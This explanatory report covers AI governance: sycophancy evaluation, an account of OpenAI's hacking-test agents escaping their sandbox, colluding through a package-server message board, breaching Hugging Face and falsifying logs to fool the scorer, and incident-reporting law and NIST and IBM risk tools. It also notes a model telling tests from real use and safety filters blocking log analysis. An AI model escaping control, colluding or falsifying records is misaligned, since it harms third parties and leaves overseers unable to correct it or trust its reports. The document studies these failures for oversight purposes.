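Chan also warns that developers under pressure to show compliance might make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. A test can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so the model learned to do well on a measure of sycophancy. If the score mainly reacts to superlatives, a model can learn to avoid them and still agree with a bad idea. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It grants that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but argues that people will find it harder to notice, which makes it more dangerous later.

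The objection is serious, but GPT-5's improvement may still have been real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. People outside OpenAI did this assessment, although it didn't test for flattery. Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

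A developer can make a target harder to game by also measuring the opposite mistake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase. But measuring both mistakes doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

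Measurements of real conversations avoid part of that problem. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The model would pass a release threshold of 10% across all such conversations, despite the higher rates on those two topics.

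## Incident response after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Its monitoring raised an alert two weeks before a serious break-in, whereas with GPT-4o, users had noticed a problem that the company's checks missed. But the staff on call advised that the work could continue. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they cooperated to break into parts of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

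### From the first stray file to the final reports

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer OpenAI technical report it summarises, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a first unexpected file to the server that supplies agents with software packages |
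| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents there |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that the package server is compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
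| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI; responders start stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
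| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports |

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last action it could recover from the intrusion was on Monday 13 July, so it probably noticed that day. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have slowed its response, although the company has not confirmed this.

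Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure different things. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days "inside our infrastructure". This fits OpenAI's records, which show that agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recovered action. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a longer span, from 9 to 13 July, which includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. OpenAI's loss of control lasted even longer, as its agents had unauthorised internet access from 8 July and responders did not begin to stop the tests until almost twelve days later.

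### Three warnings before the break-in

The internal team's observation in late May was the first warning. OpenAI has not published which team this was or whom it told.

The responders who followed up the alert of 27 June traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but they may have found an alert about hacking easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

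On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the package server. They took it offline, revoked credentials and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet other responders had identified the message board eight days earlier.

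That much is documented, but the explanation is an inference. The case looks like the failure of knowledge management that Schiff and colleagues describe, because one part of the company knew something another part needed. Responsibility may also have been scattered. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough. Misaligned incentives are possible too, since a long pause would have delayed research, but no published evidence shows anyone resumed the tests for that reason.

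The responders may also have put the problem in the wrong category. A security engineer would repair a compromised server, while a researcher who studies model behaviour would ask why the agents had attacked it. On 5 July OpenAI repaired the server well, then gave it to the same kind of agents. It now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

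Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to tests that OpenAI started on 8 July. Someone would also have had to find out why the agents behaved this way and keep the model out of the next round.

### What the framework and the sandbox covered

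OpenAI's published risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards against them are adequate. Tests such as ExploitGym measure these capabilities so that OpenAI can choose safeguards before releasing a model. After the break-in, safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

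The test ran with fewer safeguards than a released product. Leaving some out made sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But that reason applies only to safeguards that change what the model does. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag suspicious steps. The company used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests, even though reading the reasoning would not have lowered the scores.

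OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had studied the incident by then, and the monitors available in early July might have done worse.

The sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents worked, had a narrower purpose than the framework. OpenAI lists the risks that its network controls addressed: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. It does not list cooperation between agents in separate runs, even though it meant most agents to stay apart. If the list is complete, there was a translation gap within OpenAI itself, because its engineers had designed no control to keep those agents apart.

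### The logs and inventories that responders needed

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its own platform logs and from logs the agents had left on another company's service. It recovered about 17,600 actions. It tried to analyse them quickly with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

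By 16 July, neither company's records had been enough to identify the culprit. Four days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. With both sets of evidence, the companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents in less than a day.

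OpenAI might have made the connection earlier. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face about the incident only as a customer worried about its own data. Searching the records of recent hacking tests for "Hugging Face" that day would probably have turned something up. This is easier to see in hindsight, but any laboratory could easily add a step to its incident procedure to check its own agents first when another company reports an attack by unknown AI agents.

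Responders also needed to know where the model was running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. It is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company. An up-to-date inventory of running models, with an owner for each, would have served much the same purpose, and a governance team could have asked for one without knowing anything about hacking.

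### Would the law have required a report?

After a serious incident, an authority typically wants to know the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to report the "chain of events" and conduct a "root cause analysis". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

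All of this applies only if the event counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes near misses and requires actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

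California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. It covers four kinds of event:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
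- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit any of these. Agents escaped OpenAI's control, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries. The fourth kind comes closest, because Wijk and colleagues found that many agents aimed to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, however, the intended target was the automated scorer rather than a person. Lawyers could also argue about whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" deception. Under the EU definition, someone would have to show that unauthorised access to five datasets, some credentials and internal code was serious harm or a breach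 of fundamental-rights law. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts mentions a report under any of these laws. Hugging Face, as the victim, reported the attack to law enforcement.

A 15-day deadline, if one did apply, would have expired on 4 August if it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. If it ran from the alert of 27 June, it would have expired on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

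A definition that requires harm is easier to enforce and produces fewer reports about trivial events, but authorities don't hear about cases like OpenAI's on 27 June, when a report could still have prevented harm. Ezell and colleagues note that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses as well as accidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI.

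### Records for a root-cause analysis

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent; GPT-4o's sycophancy is one of their examples. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

The Hugging Face incident has plausible causes in all three groups. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting around obstacles, which is a system factor. The context included tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer. Each cause needs its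 own corrective action, so an investigator who stops at the first cause will leave the others in place.

The table compares the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend with those in this case. The last row comes from Sidhu and colleagues, who add records about the organisation.

| Record | What became available | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Over 1,000 unredacted transcripts for the outside reviewers; Hugging Face's reconstruction | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers examined |
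| System documentation and access | OpenAI's description of the training and the test environment | The exact instructions to the agents |
| Information about tools | Both companies' descriptions of the affected software | Relatively little |
| Approvals, safeguards and escalation routes | Three sentences about the alert of 27 June | Who gave the advice, why, and who could have overruled it |

The falsified entries are a problem for anyone who relies on logs as evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reviewers' finding is hard to reconcile with this, unless the report and the reviewers are describing different logs or different attempts. An investigator would want at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as the network's own log.

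The dispute over the agents' motive shows why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the chain of thought. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's August account still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. If Wijk and colleagues are right, better protection for answer keys would do little to prevent a similar break-in.

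The bottom row is the weakest, and the outside review could not improve it. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it for the assessment. They studied mainly 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. So nobody independent has published an examination of why the staff let the June test continue. Ezell and colleagues' framework could also miss this question, because none of its three groups of causes is specifically about the organisation.

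OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the review. The reviewers state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to trust reviewers who depend on OpenAI for access to the next incident.

METR has proposed a more thorough procedure, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

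### Counting and classifying incidents

There are many earlier cases to learn from. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for the report. Public databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they would miss many incidents inside laboratories.

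Classification can also change how serious an incident looks. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms. The AI Incident Database hosts several of both kinds, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. The Hugging Face case is a moderate-sized data breach when classified by harm, but it looks much more alarming when classified by cause, because a group of agents escaped its developer's control. Both labels are useful, as long as a company does not choose its response by the milder one.

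Companies also can't leave detection entirely to software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. What one team noticed in late May would fall into that category. Staff need somewhere to report odd behaviour, and whoever receives a report needs to know about the others.

### California's lawsuit and the research exemption

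On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

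The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A court has not ruled on the state's claims. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

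California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $265,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A count based on the number of people misled could be far higher. Either way, the court orders may matter more, because they could make OpenAI's voluntary promises about monitoring and containment binding.

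Criminal law seems poorly suited to this incident. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One possible reason, given by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, is that the offence requires knowingly hacking a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The argument is strongest for the model that drove the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released that same month. The exemption has a sensible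 purpose, since legislators want companies to test models before selling them, but the people at Hugging Face faced the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale.

### How much should a company publish?

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, a day after discovering it, but its first statement, OpenAI (2026), was incomplete. It credited the company's security team with discovering the activity "internally" and did not mention the earlier warnings. Readers learned about the alert of 27 June more than a month later, from the technical report. The shorter account that most people would read omits the alert.

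Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face's own technical account included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report was notably less technical and omitted the instructions the researchers gave the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

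OpenAI had good reasons to hold back some of this. Other organisations use the same package software, and a detailed description of a flaw helps attackers until the vendor fixes it and customers install the update. OpenAI gave the details to the vendor privately, as security researchers usually do. The logs also contained other people's credentials and data.

Those reasons don't apply to the decisions people made. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning who received the alert of 27 June, what they knew and why they let the test continue, but other laboratories could learn a lot because they run similar tests and have similar on-call staff. The likely risk of publishing these details is legal. California's complaint already uses the number of incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators, and a frank account of a bad decision would give the state's lawyers more evidence.

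A confidential report to an authority would reduce the security risk but not the legal one. Lawmakers could limit how plaintiffs may use such a report, but that might make it harder for the people harmed to prove their case. A simpler first step would be to require a report on every loss of control during testing, whether or not it causes harm. Companies would then have less freedom to choose which incidents to disclose, and one that reported honestly would no longer look worse than a competitor that kept quiet.

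## NIST and IBM link risk lists to controls and tests

People at OpenAI knew about sycophancy, but no release test covered it. They also knew about the agents' message board, but no control stopped it in time. Two projects try to connect known risks to tests and controls in advance. NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. IBM has built a free tool that links several risk taxonomies to each other and to tests and countermeasures. Both give engineers a better starting point than a bare list of risks. But neither specifies how much risk is acceptable, and there is little evidence yet about what engineers build with them.

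### From a framework to a catalogue

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance with four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and Map covers where a system will be used and what could go wrong there. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) also lists the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and fairness. A 2024 companion for generative AI adds twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, but an engineer who agrees with all of this may still not know what to configure.

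NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, is closer to what engineers use. Each control has a number, a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Many requirements have blanks, called parameters, that the organisation fills in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. A number in brackets marks an addition to a control, so SC-07(10) is the tenth addition to SC-07. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starter sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

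An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system or use. Its drafters select the relevant controls, reword them where necessary, fill in some of the blanks and add advice. NIST offers the AI overlays as an optional starting point.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and maps the attacks to controls. It then identifies which controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the moderate baseline, and tailors the selection to two example uses, predicting when machinery needs maintenance and screening résumés.

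### One control for a résumé screener

SC-07(10) is called "Prevent Exfiltration". Exfiltration means taking data out of a system without permission, and with AI an attacker may not need to break in. For example, someone who knows most of a former applicant's résumé could try to find out the rest by submitting many versions with different guesses and comparing the scores, because a model sometimes responds differently to data it was trained on.

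| Step | What the outline provides | What the employer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Attackers learn about the model or its training data by using the application | Which of its data would do the most harm |
| Control | SC-07(10), which is not in the moderate baseline | Whether to adopt it |
| Timing | While the model is in use and during maintenance | Who does the work |
| Test | Check whether attackers can feed in data that helps them extract more | Which attacks to simulate |
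| Frequency | May depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is | An actual interval |
| Pass mark | None | How much leakage is too much |

The outline quotes NIST's attack taxonomy: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". A tester who starts with no information about the applicants would therefore underestimate the leak, and should also test with half-complete résumés.

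The missing pass mark is deliberate. Under another sample control, SA-15(01), organisations choose their own quality metrics and acceptable levels, and should not deploy a model that falls short of them.

The outline gives eleven sample controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. The drafters add to the discussion of all eleven, but they suggest a parameter value for only one, on vulnerability scanning, and don't change the wording of any requirement. So far, nearly everything specific to AI is in the explanatory text, so an auditor who reads only the requirement may check the network and never ask about the model. The samples are only meant to illustrate the level of detail, and the finished overlay may be stricter.

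### Five use cases and a new name

The project covers five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for AI developers. NIST plans a general volume on method and four volumes of overlays, the last of which will cover both agent use cases.

NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved this to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no overlay draft newer than the January outline. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. Agents come last in the planned order, although companies already use them widely and the Hugging Face break-in showed what can go wrong.

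The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left its older documents unchanged, so the project page and the outline now use different terms for the same systems. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an engineer who maintains a résumé screener may not realize that the new title covers that tool.

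### Good for security, little help with fairness

The overlays' main advantage is familiarity. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organisations already implement SP 800-53 controls and have procedures for assessing them. One such control, AC-06, "Least Privilege", gives every person and program only the access it needs. For this control, the outline advises organisations to consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to specific data. A security engineer knows how to set this up, and an auditor knows what evidence to ask for. This should reduce the losses that Schiff and colleagues attribute to different disciplines and an excess of methods, since nobody has to learn a new vocabulary or choose among a hundred toolkits.

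The overlays also share the catalogue's limits. They are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means that only the right people see the data, nobody tampers with it, and the system works when people need it. A résumé screener could select women at a third of the rate it selects men and still meet all three goals. The outline mentions bias only as a possible side effect of a configuration change. It lists another 48 controls that NIST may include, but none mentions fairness or discrimination in its title.

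NIST responds that organisations can use the overlays together with the AI Risk Management Framework, which, unlike the overlays, covers fairness. This division of labour is sensible because security specialists are not the obvious people to decide what makes a hiring tool fair. In practice, though, auditors check the numbered security controls, while the guidance on fairness consists of suggestions, so a manager who can afford only one will probably choose security.

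### How IBM stores risks as data

IBM's taxonomy is broader. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether they arise from the training data, the use of the model, its output or non-technical causes, and includes social harms such as job losses and reduced cultural diversity. IBM has since added a category for agents.

The accompanying tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores the atlas and other taxonomies as structured text files that a program can search. IBM's *Concepts* now calls it AI Atlas Nexus. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that comes with nine taxonomies, including NIST's and MIT's, and lets organisations add their own. Each row of a separate table names two corresponding entries and the relation between them, in a vocabulary that libraries and biologists also use to connect their catalogues.

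The next table gives examples of these relations, mostly from *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). Eticas, an auditing company, uses the same vocabulary, and IBM's tool includes the Eticas taxonomy. The last example is invented.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People can use the two entries interchangeably for most searches | Eticas's leakage of personal data, and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
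| Close | Similar enough for some purposes | Leakage of personal data, and NIST's "data privacy" |
| Broad | The second entry covers more | Worse outcomes for protected groups, and NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization" |
| Narrow | The second entry covers less | Leakage of personal data, and the EU AI Act's rule on confidentiality attacks |
| Related | Connected, but neither includes the other | False answers, and people's excessive trust in them |

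Software can chain exact matches together, according to BioPortal, a repository of biomedical vocabularies. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, a program may treat A and C as a match, even though nobody has compared them. One careless exact match can therefore attach a test to the wrong risk several taxonomies away. Close matches don't chain this way, so a cautious editor will prefer them.

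Most taxonomies are not available in this form. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that researchers have mostly published them as text in papers, while MIT's is a spreadsheet. They developed two vocabularies, AIRO and VAIR, that companies can use to describe an AI use and its risks in a form that authorities and other companies' software can read. They had to work through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group maintains, now includes both vocabularies. It is not an official web standard, so companies that exchange such files have to agree to use it.

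### "Confabulation" in a medical chatbot

Vejsbjerg and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. The user describes the chatbot in a few sentences and picks a taxonomy, in this case NIST's. A language model then proposes risks for the user to review, including data privacy, information integrity and "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated but false output.

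The user clicks on "confabulation" and gets its definition, the matching entries in other taxonomies, and the controls and benchmarks linked to it. IBM's atlas calls the same risk "hallucination". The controls can be recommended actions, some taken by IBM from NIST's framework, or detectors that run alongside the chatbot as programs. The user can download everything as a file and give it to the developers. IBM's *Examples* also includes a link to ARES, which runs robustness tests for the risks of a particular use.

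IBM's detectors include Granite Guardian, a family of models that judge whether a prompt or reply meets a given criterion, such as containing a hallucination. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* describes a risk score between 0 and 1 and recommends flagging or restricting anything that scores 0.8 or higher. If the medical chatbot accurately repeats a wrong dose from an outdated leaflet, a detector that compares the reply with the leaflet is unlikely to give it a high score, even though the dose could harm the patient.

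The links between taxonomies can also mislead people. IBM's atlas links its hallucination entry to a related risk, "overreliance", from a list by OWASP, a software security community. Hallucination is a fault in the model's output, while overreliance means that people trust the output too much. Someone who starts from overreliance could follow the link to a hallucination benchmark, get a good result and still not know whether patients check the advice. The atlas does distinguish the two risks, with a separate entry for over- and under-reliance.

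*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) notes that for many governance, compliance and societal risks, there is no part of the system to attach a detector to. For example, a program monitoring a chatbot can't detect that the chatbot is putting nurses out of work. For these risks, the tool can at most recommend actions for people to take.

There is little published evidence that the tool helps. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration, positive informal feedback and interest from customers. They did not compare teams that used the tool with teams that did not.

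### Can a language model choose the relevant risks?

The tool's first step depends on a language model to pick the risks, and a related experiment gives some reason for caution. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, tested whether software can identify which risks apply to a use. They rewrote 200 real incidents from the AI Incident Database as descriptions of planned systems, and had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs in which the risk supposedly did not apply. They then compared GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with their own system, LITMUS, which searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. Each system judged two statements per case, one saying that the risk applied and one saying that it did not.

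| Wording and system | False alarms (of 120) | Missed risks (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| "Is a risk": GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 1 |
| "Is a risk": LITMUS | 33 | 4 |
| "Is not a risk": GPT-OSS-120B | 55 | 0 |
| "Is not a risk": LITMUS | 11 | 23 |

The language model missed almost no real risks but raised many false alarms. A governance team relying on it could get a long list with no way to tell which entries deserve attention. LITMUS did much better on false alarms with the negative wording, but it missed 23 real risks. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to the wording, which is hard to reconcile with a change from 4 missed risks to 23.

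The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. In one of the failures, LITMUS searched for evidence about a similar system, found research on accurate house-price models and ruled out the risk. It also counts a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk, so it can dismiss new risks that have not been studied yet.

These results do not come from a test of Risk Atlas Nexus, and the 120 invented pairs are weak ground truth. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge the deeper problem that two well-informed experts can reasonably disagree about whether a risk is relevant, and they leave that judgement to people.

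### Where the frameworks agree

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the eight public categories of the Eticas taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and taxonomies. Their results give these counts:

| Category | Frameworks with an exact or close match | With only a weaker match | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
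| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agents | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The frameworks broadly agree on bias, privacy, transparency and security, at least on what to call them. A single matching subcategory is enough for a framework to count, so these figures are weak evidence of how thoroughly it covers a topic. They also depend on matching that Eticas's own auditors did by hand.

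The five frameworks with a close match for agents are IBM's atlas, an academic taxonomy called AIR 2024, and three documents written specifically for agents. The EU AI Act and NIST's framework have only weaker matches, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say this is because the major frameworks were written before companies began to use agents widely. Environmental impact has even less coverage by this count.

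A law can still apply when a match is missing. Agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, so a company whose agent screens résumés has the same high-risk duties as one with an ordinary résumé screener. But the company with the agent gets less help working out what those duties mean for software that acts on its own.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) started from the law in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They split Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 (31%) directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data or people trusting the system too readily. Another 40 require a process, and 20 require documentation. A tool that starts from risks and looks for controls could easily miss the other 60.

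Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 sources of risk from the Act. They found that it does not explicitly address some sources that taxonomies usually include, such as distribution shift, when real data gradually stops resembling the training data. Article 9 still requires providers to look for foreseeable risks that the Act does not name, so the list is a minimum. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution. They agreed least on which requirements concern AI risks, and lawyers might have classified the requirements differently.

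Dhiman's more basic objection is that crosswalks can make different obligations look interchangeable. Under the AI Act, a résumé screener is usually high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list. Under NIST's framework, the risk depends on how likely and how serious the harm is in the particular setting. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's procedures. A crosswalk can put all three in one row, but meeting one doesn't prove that a company meets the others. Dhiman proposes a shared library of controls and evidence that keeps the three assessments separate. This seems right, though nobody has tested the proposal in a company over time.

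### What a passed test leaves open

Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further than most taxonomies by following one risk, leakage of personal data, through to a grade. The figures come from a published benchmark of GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. The testers put an email address into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed it. The model never did so when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but it did in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three.

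Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines the grade. The three results score 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E, the lowest. The average leak rate of 45% would have hidden how quickly the rate rose from one test to the next. An auditor who had run only the first test would have found nothing wrong, and the link from the risk to the test would have seemed just as sound.

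IBM's atlas lists this problem among its risks. "Unrepresentative risk testing" means test inputs don't match those in real use, and "incorrect risk testing" means a metric measures only part of the risk or the wrong risk.

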